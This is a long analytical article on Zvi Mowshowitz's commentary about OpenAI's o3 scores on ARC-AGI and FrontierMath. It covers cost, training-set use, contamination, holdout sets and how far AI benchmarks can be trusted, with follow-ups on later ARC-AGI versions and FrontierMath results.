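# Zvi Mowshowitz on ARC-AGI, FrontierMath and the reliability of AI benchmarks

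## The two tests and OpenAI's o3 announcement

Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter on artificial intelligence. He publishes a long roundup every week and a separate review when a major model comes out. In both he quotes researchers, company staff and critics at length, with his own comments in between. In April 2025 he told Nathan Labenz, on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is o3 AGI?*, that his posts are "canon" and his spoken remarks are off the cuff.

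On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced a model called o3, with test scores well above those of earlier models. Two of the tests, ARC-AGI and FrontierMath, had seemed likely to remain difficult for AI models for years. Mowshowitz reviewed the announcement ten days later, and his interpretation of those two scores, then and afterwards, is a useful case for considering how far AI benchmarks can be trusted.

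### What a benchmark is

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Suppose a tester writes 120 logic puzzles. She publishes 20 with answers as a training set, which developers may use to teach their models what the puzzles look like, and scores models on the other 100. At first, one model solves 40 and another solves 60. A few years later, every leading model solves 97 or 98. The benchmark is now saturated, meaning the scores are too close together to distinguish the leading models.

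Suppose that 30 of the 100 scored puzzles leak onto a website and end up, with their answers, in a developer's training data. A model that can solve half of all new puzzles gets those 30 from memory and solves 35 of the remaining 70, so it scores 65 instead of 50. This is an example of contamination, in which test material shapes a model before scoring and the score then overstates its ability on new problems. A tester who has to share her puzzles with a developer can keep some back as a holdout set. If the model solves 80% of the puzzles its developer has seen and 50% of the holdout set, she has good reason to distrust the first figure.

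### ARC-AGI-1

The AI researcher François Chollet explained the reasoning behind ARC-AGI in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. By that definition, a high score after heavy practice is poor evidence of intelligence, because practice can produce skill at almost anything. Chollet therefore wanted a test that nobody could practise for.

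His answer was a collection of grid puzzles, which *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. Each task shows the solver a few pairs of grids, typically three. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours. One hidden rule, different for every task, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In an easy task, the rule might be to fill the inside of every closed outline. The solver has to infer the rule, apply it to a new grid and produce the result cell by cell, with two attempts. The tasks require no language or facts about the world, only the sort of knowledge children have by about age four, such as what an object is and how to count.

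The first version, ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 tasks. The public training set contains 400 easy ones, and another 400 harder ones are public so that researchers can test their own systems. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, does not publish the remaining 200. It uses 100 of them, the private set, for competition entries that run without internet access, and the other 100, the semi-private set, to score outside companies' models. The semi-private tasks have to pass through the companies' own services, and Chollet and colleagues accept that some may have leaked that way.

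People find the puzzles easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks. In a New York University study, 99% of the public evaluation tasks were solved by at least one of the ten online workers who tried them, though that is a much looser standard than one person's score. Language models did badly for years. GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4o scored 5% on the semi-private set in 2024, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 18%. Systems built for the test did better, and the best score on the semi-private set before o3 was 53.6%. But the entries to the first competition, in 2020, could together solve 49% of the private set by brute-force search through large numbers of simple programs, so scores below about half were weak evidence of the ability Chollet had in mind. The competition's grand prize required 85%.

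### FrontierMath

By late 2024 the leading models scored above 90% on the popular mathematics benchmarks. On 8 November the research organisation Epoch AI announced FrontierMath as a replacement to address this saturation. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes the benchmark as hundreds of original problems from a collaboration with more than 60 mathematicians. Specialists typically need hours or days to solve one problem. Epoch published five samples and withheld the rest.

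Every FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, such as a large integer or a symbolic expression, that a short program can check. One sample asks for a degree 19 polynomial with specified properties. Reviewers looked for shortcuts and aimed to keep the chance of a correct guess below 1%. This format makes scoring quick and objective, but nobody marks the reasoning, so a model can get credit for a correct answer reached through a faulty argument. Epoch gave six leading models ample time and let them write and run code, but none solved more than 2% of the problems.

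When OpenAI announced o3, many people repeated comments by two Fields medallists, Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers, on how hard FrontierMath is. Both had been looking at research-level problems, which are a minority of the test. Elliot Glazer of Epoch put about a quarter of the problems at the level of top undergraduate and olympiad competitions, half at a level that needs serious graduate training, and the last quarter at research level. A score of 25% could in principle come from the first group alone, although Glazer said o3 had solved problems in all three.

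The answers were also less reliable than Epoch first thought. In 2024 a second review of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch thought most of the flags were correct. A month later Epoch corrected 135 problems and deleted 12, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). The 2026 collection includes harder problems that were not in o3's 2024 test, so the share of faulty problems in that test may have been different.

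### What OpenAI announced

The announcement closed a twelve-day series of launches. In *Live blog*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) gives the event's title as "Early evals for OpenAI o3". OpenAI presented the model's scores but did not release it. Like its predecessor o1, o3 is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones.

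Nat McAleese of OpenAI summarised the results in a thread that Mowshowitz reprinted in *o3, Oh My* (2024). Some of the comparison figures below come from *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* (2024), a freelance journalist's account of the same announcement.

| Test | Task | o3's score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (semi-private set) | Infer the rule behind grid puzzles | 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times the computation | o1-preview: 18% |
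| FrontierMath | Solve unpublished mathematics problems | 25.2% | Earlier models: 2% at most |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer doctoral-level science questions | 87.7% | o1: 78%; human experts: about 70% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in open-source software | 71.7% | Best score at the start of December: 55% |
| Codeforces | Solve programming contest problems | Rating above 2,700 | Median gold medallist at the International Olympiad in Informatics: 2,469 |

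McAleese wrote that scores this strong might make people fear that test material had accidentally slipped into training. He offered ARC-AGI and FrontierMath as test sets that were "strongly guaranteed uncontaminated", because the semi-private ARC tasks and nearly all of FrontierMath had never been on the internet. SWE-bench takes its tasks from public code, so a model trained on internet data may have seen some of them. For Codeforces, OpenAI used recent contests that the model had not seen.

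ARC-AGI also had an independent check. Chollet and colleagues suspect that a system has been fitted to the known tasks if its scores on the public and semi-private sets differ by more than ten points. ARC Prize itself ran the o3 tests, and its report *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives both scores at two levels of computation. The gap was about seven points at the lower level (82.8% public, 75.7% semi-private) and four at the higher (91.5% and 87.5%). Both gaps are below ten points, so these scores give no reason to suspect a leak.

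Even so, keeping the tests secret from the public protected them less than McAleese's phrase implied. OpenAI had trained o3 on part of ARC's public training set, and it had paid for FrontierMath and held most of its problems.

### Mowshowitz's verdict

Mowshowitz was cautious at first. In his roundup of that week, *AI #96* (2024), he called o3 "a big deal" and said that it was hard to know how big. In his full review on 30 December, he described the improvement on ARC-AGI as "rather mind-blowing", even allowing for the large sums OpenAI had spent on each puzzle, and used three section headings to say that a benchmark had "fallen". He also thought a second jump of the same size would take longer. Part of the gain came from spending over $1,000 on a task, and a company can increase spending like that only so many times.

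Some people went further and declared that o3 was AGI, or artificial general intelligence, including a member of OpenAI's own preparedness team who later deleted the post. Definitions of AGI vary, and Mowshowitz told Labenz that he means a system that can take over cognitive work wherever someone needs it. He responded to the claims about o3 under the heading "This is Almost Certainly Not AGI". He wrote that o3 would be AGI if it were as good at most tasks as it was at coding and mathematics, but it was not. He had not used the model, but he argued that OpenAI would have talked about a true AGI very differently. He also argued that o1 had already shown that this kind of model is strong in fields where written reasoning helps most and a computer can easily check the result.

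The second ground is stronger because it follows from the training method. Reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. A program can compare a number with the right answer or run code against a set of tests millions of times, but it can't settle whether a business plan is sound. Four of the five tests in the table have answers that a machine can check this way, and the fifth, GPQA, nearly fits too because its science questions have known answers. The announcement therefore reported results mostly on the kinds of tasks where Mowshowitz expected o3 to do best. A commenter on *o3* (2024), a summary of the announcement on the forum LessWrong, raised the same objection to FrontierMath, where generating many candidate answers and testing them should work especially well.

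Chollet agreed. He called o3 a genuine breakthrough but did not think it was AGI, since it still failed some very easy tasks. The economist Robin Hanson said people had already seen dozens of tests on which AI reached human level, and might see dozens more before AGI arrived. Mowshowitz accepted this for tests in general but doubted that there were dozens left like ARC-AGI, whose designer had tried to make general intelligence necessary for a good score.

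Mowshowitz wrote that it "seems plausible" that o3 was "AGI-level specifically at coding". He considered coding the most important field, and expected AGI in general to follow soon after a model reached that level in it. One reader objected that the scores did not support the premise. With 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, o3 still failed more than a quarter of the repairs. The reader thought o3 was a giant step forward but had not reached AGI level even in its best subjects. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly said that far more people could beat o3 on SWE-bench than could score 25% on FrontierMath.

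The objection is a good one. o3's Codeforces rating of above 2,700 put it at about 175th place among human competitors, but contest problems are short and self-contained, and, unlike most paid programming, they come with a precise statement of what the program must do. SWE-bench is closer to paid work, and o3's result there was much less exceptional. Elsewhere in the review, Mowshowitz wrote of software engineering that he "would not say it has fallen". Another reader also disputed the larger inference, arguing that a system with o3's level of skill in every field would still lack long-term memory and the ability to keep learning, and would struggle with messy tasks that nobody had clearly defined.

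The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 differed from the one ARC Prize had tested. Mowshowitz could now use it, and in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You* (2025) he found it "modestly more intelligent" than what came before. He attributed most of its value to its skill with tools such as web search. He told Labenz that o3 was "obviously not AGI".

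## Did o3's ARC-AGI score mean what it seemed to mean?

During the 2024 contest, the best competition score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024). o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set within the public leaderboard's $10,000 spending limit, but its 87.5% score required spending far more. People argued about how much the scores had cost and whether OpenAI had prepared the model for the test, but nobody seriously disputed the scores themselves.

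### What the scores cost

OpenAI asked ARC Prize to run o3 at two settings. The model produced 6 samples (separate runs) for each puzzle at the cheaper setting and 1,024 at the expensive one.

On the day of the announcement, Willison noted that the cheaper run on the 400 public puzzles had cost $6,677, or about $17 each. ARC Prize gave no price for the expensive run but estimated that it took 172 times the computation, so he multiplied and got $1,148,444. This assumes that the ratio was the same for every set of puzzles. ARC Prize also published the number of tokens, the fragments of text that companies charge for, in each run. The expensive run used about 170 times as many tokens as the cheaper one on the semi-private puzzles, but only 86 times as many on the public ones. At the original rate of about $60 per million tokens, the costs of the four runs work out as follows.

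| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $2,000 |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $342,000 |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $6,700 |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $570,000 |

Mowshowitz wrote of paying "$20 a shot", or "$1m+ for the whole test at the high end". The first figure fits the semi-private puzzles. The second is slightly high if "the whole test" means both the semi-private and public sets, which together cost about $912,000 at the expensive setting. If it means the public set alone, the second figure is nearly double the actual cost. ARC Prize has since adopted a price of $80 per million tokens, which brings the total for both sets to $1.2 million.

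ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. On the semi-private set, spending an extra $340,000 yielded about 12 more correct answers, at nearly $29,000 each. Mowshowitz called this "at least one big catch". The grand prize required an efficient system to score 85%, and o3 passed 85% only in the run that broke the spending limit. He added that the contest's standard of about $0.10 per puzzle was far below the cost of human work, so o3 could miss it and still be impressive.

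Spending can't fully explain the score, though. Chollet pointed out in ARC Prize's report that GPT-4 could not have scored that high with any amount of extra computation.

### The dispute over the training set

The same report disclosed that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 300 of the 400 puzzles in the public training set. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training and did not know how much of the score came from it.

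Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims made for language models, said this raised "serious questions about yesterday's announcement". He later added that a true AGI would not need to train on the training set. A critic on LessWrong first called the training cheating, then withdrew the word because the rules allow it, but still argued that ARC is in effect two tests. The first measures whether a system that developers have prepared on sample puzzles can solve new ones, and the second measures whether a general model can solve a kind of puzzle it was never trained on. Earlier language models had taken the second test and o3 had taken the first, so the critic thought comparing their scores was misleading. The critic also suspected that OpenAI would have published a score without the training if it had been as good.

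Rythm Garg of OpenAI replied, in a comment that Mowshowitz reprinted, that the team "wasn't thinking about arc" while training o3. He said that the ARC puzzles were "a tiny fraction" of o3's training data and that the team had done no further specialised training on the final model.

Chollet knew about the training and still thought the score showed real progress in adapting to new tasks. In his account, earlier language models store a vast number of small learned procedures and fetch the one that best fits the prompt, so they fail when a puzzle needs a procedure they don't have. He suggested that o3 builds a new one by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, with a second model rating how promising each one is. He presented this as speculation, and Mowshowitz thought it just as likely that o3 was "deeply similar to o1, only better".

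Mowshowitz defended training o3 on the ARC-AGI training set because that is what a training set is for. He asked why anyone would leave out good data, even if they had no plans to take the test. People who want to do well on a task also practise on examples.

He then compared o3 with the previous record-holding systems, which he wrote had trained "not only on the test set" but on "a much larger synthetic test set". He almost certainly meant "training set" both times, because nobody outside ARC Prize had the answers to the private puzzles, and artificial puzzles made for practice are training material by definition. Some ARC systems do train on test puzzles in one sense, by adjusting themselves to the example pairs in each new puzzle before answering it, but those pairs are part of the question and the answer stays hidden.

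Given this, Mowshowitz thought it was to o3's credit that it had trained on 300 puzzles and been given a very plain instruction. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, had also been struck by the instruction, which began "Find the common rule that maps an input grid to an output grid." Mowshowitz thought that building a test that training can't help with was "a super hard trick to pull off", and that ARC was "an excellent try and it still didn't work".

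This answers the charge of cheating but not the LessWrong critic's complaint. The earlier record-holders were specialised puzzle solvers, and nobody took their scores as a sign of general intelligence. People were excited about o3 because they compared it with general models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview, and how much the specialised systems had trained is irrelevant to that comparison. Mowshowitz seems to have seen this. He wrote that the "real objection" was that OpenAI had presented the results as more impressive than they were, and he did not try to rebut it. He also agreed that a model able to solve puzzles unlike anything in its training would be more impressive.

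The puzzles could have had a substantial effect even though there were few of them. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small model trained from scratch on only ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden. After an hour and a half of training on one consumer graphics card, the model solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles. It can't use language or do anything besides ARC puzzles. A model can evidently learn a lot about how ARC works from a thousand or so puzzles. On the same public set, o3 scored 82.8% at its cheaper setting, so this kind of ARC training falls well short of explaining the whole result.

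### Large grids

Mowshowitz made another concession, unrelated to training, when he quoted an analysis by the researcher Mike Bober-Irizar. Bober-Irizar had found that language models do much worse on ARC puzzles as the grids get bigger, while people find large grids no harder than small ones. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, the number that o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1, could solve fell by 80%.

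A person sees a grid all at once, but a language model receives it as a long string of numbers, in which a cell and the one directly below it may be 30 numbers apart. Most ARC tasks contain between about 500 and 2,000 cells in total, and Bober-Irizar thought o3 was the first model that could handle that many reliably. If so, earlier models may have been able to reason through many of these puzzles but failed because they lost track of the grid. A modest improvement in keeping track would then make many puzzles solvable at the same time and raise the score sharply.

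Mowshowitz wrote that "perhaps most" of o3's success came from its ability to hold the whole problem "in its head", and that this "wouldn't be as big a general leap". He was right to say "perhaps", because the enlargement experiment tested o1-mini. It shows that a problem's size can cause failures, but not how many of o3's extra successes came from handling size better. His explanation makes the step from o1 to o3 look smaller, but only because it implies that o1's score understated how well o1 could reason.

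### The o3 that OpenAI released

In April 2025 ARC Prize tested the public version of o3. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the model scored 41% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles at the low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but answers to the easier puzzles tended to come back first, so ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

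The drop to 53% doesn't show how much ARC training had raised o3's December score, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. It told ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, with less computation available for each answer and no direct training on ARC. It had also adapted the model for chat and taught it to read images. Any of these changes could have lowered the score. To isolate the effect of the 300 puzzles, someone would have to test a version of the December model that hadn't been trained on them, using the same amount of computation.

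The retest counts against the strongest version of the objection. One commenter Mowshowitz quoted had claimed that o3 reasoned no better than its predecessor and that its whole gain came from training on ARC. If so, a version without that training should have scored close to o1-preview's 18%. The retested version scored 53%, which preserved 35 of the about 58 points by which the December model's cheaper run had beaten o1-preview. It had probably still been exposed to some ARC material indirectly, since the public puzzles are widely available online, but the same was true of earlier models.

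The commenter had based the claim on a score of 30% on ARC-AGI-2, the next version of the test. That number came from a forecast by Chollet, who had written that o3 might score below 30% on the new puzzles even with heavy computation, while a smart person would score over 95%. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that o3's results on other benchmarks showed better reasoning across the board. Mowshowitz quoted the exchange without taking a side.

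### ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-2 appeared in March 2025. It keeps the coloured grids but uses harder rules, such as rules that interact or that depend on symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. The released o3 scored 1.9% at the low setting and 2.9% at medium. Grid size is unlikely to be the main reason, because the same model read ARC-AGI-1's grids well enough to solve half the puzzles. Whatever ability o3 had gained did not extend to these more complicated rules, at least with the computation available in the released version.

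This gap closed quickly. By March 2026 the leading models had gone from 3% to about 50%, a rise that The Rundown AI's *ARC-AGI-3 Resets Frontier AI Scoreboard* (2026) attributes to laboratories spending millions on training for earlier versions of the test. In the competition, where systems run offline on limited hardware, the winning score in 2025 was 24%. A year later four teams passed 85%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Yi-Chia Chen's system scored highest, with 91.25% on the hidden puzzles, and won the first grand prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

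*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems. Several copies of an openly available language model each write a short program to turn the first grid of a pair into the second. They test their programs on the examples, and another copy inspects the results and revises the answers. In 2024 Chollet said the lack of such a check was a weakness of o3, which reasoned in sentences that it couldn't run against the examples. The system Frieder describes scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four modest graphics processors for twelve hours. That nearly equals o3's best score on the easier test, a result that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

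Mowshowitz remarked that it is hard to build a test that training can't help with, and the history of ARC-AGI-2 supports this. Once a version is public, developers can practise on it and adapt their methods to it. According to Faisal, even a tiny 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored nearly 36% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

ARC Prize changed the format altogether for ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet (2026) introduced in March 2026. The solver plays a series of unfamiliar games and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the solver needs compared with people playing for the first time. Chollet reports that people can solve all the games, while the leading AI models scored below 1%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score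 in July was still only 7.78%.

Part of the difficulty came from the test setup. OpenAI was puzzled that a model that had settled an open problem in mathematics did so badly at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's scores tripled once it could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense its history when that grew too long.

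ARC Prize now reports results for both arrangements. In its standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The alternative, a "provider adapter", preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), and the other two rows come from Faisal.

| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
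|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard setup is the fairer way to compare companies, and the adapter is closer to how a customer would use the model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%, so the choice of setup can change which model looks best. Higher spending doesn't explain the higher scores, since GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the adapter cost about $19,000, against $26,000 for its 62.7% on the standard setup. Bober-Irizar explained the o3 result in a similar way. In both cases, a low score partly reflected a limit on what the model could keep in view, and when that limit was removed, the score rose far more than the model's reasoning changed.

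ARC Prize had also made the human standard slightly easier to match. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the organization changed the baseline for each level from the second-best player to the median one, to reduce the influence of lucky runs. The change raised scores only marginally. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, said success on ARC-AGI was "great and impressive" but did not prove AGI. He expected the model to struggle with open-ended real-world tasks, and thought the key unknown was how robust its new abilities were. Mowshowitz gave a similar warning about o3 in 2024, saying its ARC score was not "a direct harbinger of AGI".

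Chollet proposed a different sign of AGI in his ARC Prize report on o3, writing that it will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. According to Faisal, ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether a system can come up with new ideas. Most people don't find that easy, so the choice may mean that the tasks Chollet described are getting harder to find.

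## FrontierMath: who paid, who had the problems, and what the score was worth

Epoch AI did not say who had paid for FrontierMath when it launched the benchmark on 8 November 2024. On 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3, Epoch posted a fifth version of its paper, in which it thanked OpenAI for the first time "for their support in creating the benchmark". It did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and could read most of them.

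On 18 January 2025, meemi, a user of the forum LessWrong, objected that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. To prevent leaks, Epoch had asked them to sign non-disclosure agreements and keep the problems out of email and shared online editors. Meemi believed most of them expected Epoch alone to hold the problems and run the test. Within days, Fortune (2025) wrote of "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

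Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied on the forum, confirmed the funding and apologised. He said the contract had barred Epoch from naming its funder until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have "negotiated harder". Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, without saying which. It conceded in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published later that month, that despite the contract it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

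### What OpenAI had

OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns all of them. Epoch told Mowshowitz, in a statement he printed in *AI #100* (2025), that it had given OpenAI about 200 of the problems in early December 2024. The two organisations then agreed to pick 50 of the remaining 100 as a holdout set. OpenAI would receive the holdout questions but not the solutions, run its model on the questions, and send the output to Epoch for marking. At the time of the statement, Epoch had finished about 70 of those 100 problems and had not yet chosen the 50.

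Epoch therefore had not checked the December score against a holdout set. Besiroglu's forum reply had suggested otherwise by mentioning a holdout set that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit at about the same time that Epoch was still developing the set. Glazer also expected to test o3 on problems OpenAI had never seen, which is stricter than the arrangement Epoch described to Mowshowitz.

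OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Mikhail Samin, one of the first people to respond to Besiroglu, told Epoch to get the promise in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. A contributing mathematician doubted that a written promise would help much, since outsiders could hardly check it and developers often train on test data without noticing.

### How people judged the arrangement

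Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's partial access was "much better than full access" but that it "definitely gives OpenAI an advantage". OpenAI could run most of the test itself as often as it liked, while other companies could ask Epoch to test their models. He called the verbal agreement a "pinky promise" and wrote that "presumably they still hill climb on the results". Hill climbing means repeatedly adjusting a model, or choosing between versions of it, based on its test score, without training on the test itself.

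Mowshowitz guessed that the secrecy arose because OpenAI keeps its deals with all data vendors confidential, nobody there saw why a benchmark should be different, and Epoch was unwilling to negotiate hard enough. He did not think it was part of a plan to oversell o3. Besiroglu's own account supports the point about Epoch. Mowshowitz was slightly generous, though, in crediting the arrangement with "a substantial holdout" when the holdout was still a plan.

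Gary Marcus was much harsher. He wrote that OpenAI had "made a mockery of the benchmark process" by advertising a result on a test its competitors could not try. He was responding to Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and had confirmed that companies such as xAI could not get access to FrontierMath. Marcus later corrected himself, saying that competitors could take the test but could not see the full set of problems and solutions. His other main complaint still applied. OpenAI had not published which problems o3 solved or how it reasoned about them, so outsiders could not check for memorised answers. Marcus went on to call the o3 presentation "rigged", but he had no direct evidence.

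Samin made a different complaint, that some of the mathematicians had unknowingly helped OpenAI build more capable models. They distrusted the company and would not have wanted to help, because they feared that advanced AI could threaten human survival.

The economist Paul Romer criticized the planned holdout in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. He argued that if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, OpenAI could pay others to do the same. He also disputed Glazer's view that OpenAI had no incentive to lie. Glazer was assuming that liars lose more when caught than they gain beforehand, and Romer replied that a technology company may only need people to believe it until it has won the market. He was right that such a holdout can't stop a company determined to cheat, but it does make casual hill climbing harder, because a developer without the answers can't automatically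 score every new version of a model.

The mathematician Daniel Litt, who had written one of the problems, said his experience had been good and that he did not feel misled. Glazer personally believed the 25% was legitimate, though he said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test. Others thought OpenAI had little reason to cheat because the truth would soon come out. That argument holds only if the public gets the model OpenAI tested, but OpenAI released a different one in April 2025.

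Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested that hidden complications of this kind were useful to OpenAI because supporters could believe the result while sceptics dismissed it, and the company gained from both reactions. Mowshowitz assumed this was "too clever by half".

### How a score can rise without training

Epoch can score a company's finished model, but a company that holds the answers can also score small experimental models and half-trained versions, and use the results to decide what to do next. Several commenters on meemi's post thought this was the real value of OpenAI's access. Using the problems this way also makes the score less trustworthy, even if nobody trains on them.

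Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a company has 20 versions of a model, all equally good, each able to solve 25% of problems of a certain kind. It tests them on 200 such problems. Luck will push some scores above 25% and others below it, and the typical size of the error, called the standard error, is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.031,

or about 3 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of 20 scores will on average be about 1.9 standard errors too high. The company picks that version and reports about 31%, although the model is no better than the other 19.

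In practice, the errors would not be fully independent, because versions of the same model tend to solve the same problems. In the extreme case, if every version solved the same 50 problems and failed the other 150, all 20 would score 25% and choosing the best one would gain nothing. Six points is therefore closer to an upper limit than a prediction for this example.

If the company also had to take a holdout test of 50 problems, the standard error on that score would be about 6 points, as large as the inflation the test is supposed to reveal. The score on the 200 problems has sampling error too, so the two scores would have to differ by about 13 points before luck became an unlikely explanation. A holdout of this size can expose a model that has memorised the answers, but it will usually miss modest hill climbing.

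The same arithmetic limits what hill climbing can explain about o3. If 20 equally good versions could each solve 2% of the problems, which was the earlier record, the luckiest would score only about 4%, far below o3's 25%. A company can also hill climb by repeatedly keeping the training changes that raise the score. That produces real improvement on this kind of problem, though some of it may not carry over to other mathematics.

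OpenAI had little time to do this with o3. The problem set it appears to have used is dated 26 November 2024, less than four weeks before the announcement. Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". Outsiders can't check his statement, but the dates make it plausible. Hill climbing is a more serious concern for later models, because OpenAI had the problems throughout their development.

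### From 25% to 10%

OpenAI's chart at the December launch had two bars for o3 on FrontierMath. The lighter bar reached 25.2%, the widely repeated figure, and the darker one was at 10% or below. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* interprets them as two levels of computation, with six attempts per problem for the darker bar and the best of about 1,000 for the lighter one. Those attempt counts match the ones ARC Prize published for its own test of o3, but OpenAI did not say what settings it had used for FrontierMath.

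OpenAI reported that its next model, o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, solved 32% of the problems when it could run Python code, but Epoch measured 11% in its own test. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, according to *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025).

| Model | Tester | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3, December 2024 version | OpenAI | 25.2% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort, with Python | OpenAI | 32% |
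| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | Epoch | 11% |
| o3, April 2025 release | Epoch | About 10% |
| o4-mini | Epoch | 15–19% |

In his April review, Mowshowitz commented on the new o3 result in response to the mathematician Johannes Schmitt, who had found the mini models much better at solving mathematics problems in one go. Mowshowitz was struck that o4-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, was "doing great here" and that "it's only o3 that suffers". The same thing had happened on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. He wrote "I think that's a big hint" but did not say what it hinted at. The comment is about why o3 ranked below its smaller relatives and does not explain the drop from 25% to 10%.

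Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that Epoch's results may differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI used a better scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts), more test-time compute (computation spent while answering), or a different set of problems. OpenAI's set had 180 problems and Epoch's had 290.

The change of problems can't account for the whole drop. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. Even if o3 had failed all 110 additional problems, it would still have scored nearly 16% on the full 290. This assumes the larger set contains all of the smaller one, which should be roughly true.

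Access to Python alone doesn't explain the gap either, because Epoch's setup also lets models run code. OpenAI may have given its models better tools or more time to use them. Epoch, for instance, stops a program after 30 seconds.

Test-time compute is the explanation with the best evidence. The lower bar on OpenAI's own chart was already close to the 10% that Epoch later measured. Glazer, who had read o3-mini's reasoning from the high-scoring run, said the model had reasoned for far longer than ordinary users could make it, and had often used the time to catch its own mistakes. Epoch's limits were tighter. In November 2025 Epoch raised the number of tokens a model could use on each problem tenfold, to a million, because models kept running out, so the limit in the April test would have been about 100,000.

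More attempts also help. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* reports that by October 2025 the best single run had solved 29% of the problems, while 57% had been solved by at least one model in at least one run. A system that makes many attempts still has to choose which answer to submit, so it can't achieve the full gain.

The model had also changed. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the released o3 for cost and general usefulness, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The changes probably lowered its score, but nobody outside OpenAI can measure by how much without access to the December version.

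### The holdout results

The remaining possibility is contamination. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) compares how GPT-5.4 Pro did on problems whose solutions OpenAI had and on problems whose solutions OpenAI did not have. On the main collection, the model solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second. On Tier 4, a later set of harder problems, it solved 25% of the first group and 55% of the second. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant.

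These results make large-scale memorisation unlikely for GPT-5.4 Pro. They can't rule out a smaller advantage, because the main collection's holdout has only 53 problems and a ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. They also don't resolve doubts about the December score, which came from a different model more than a year earlier.

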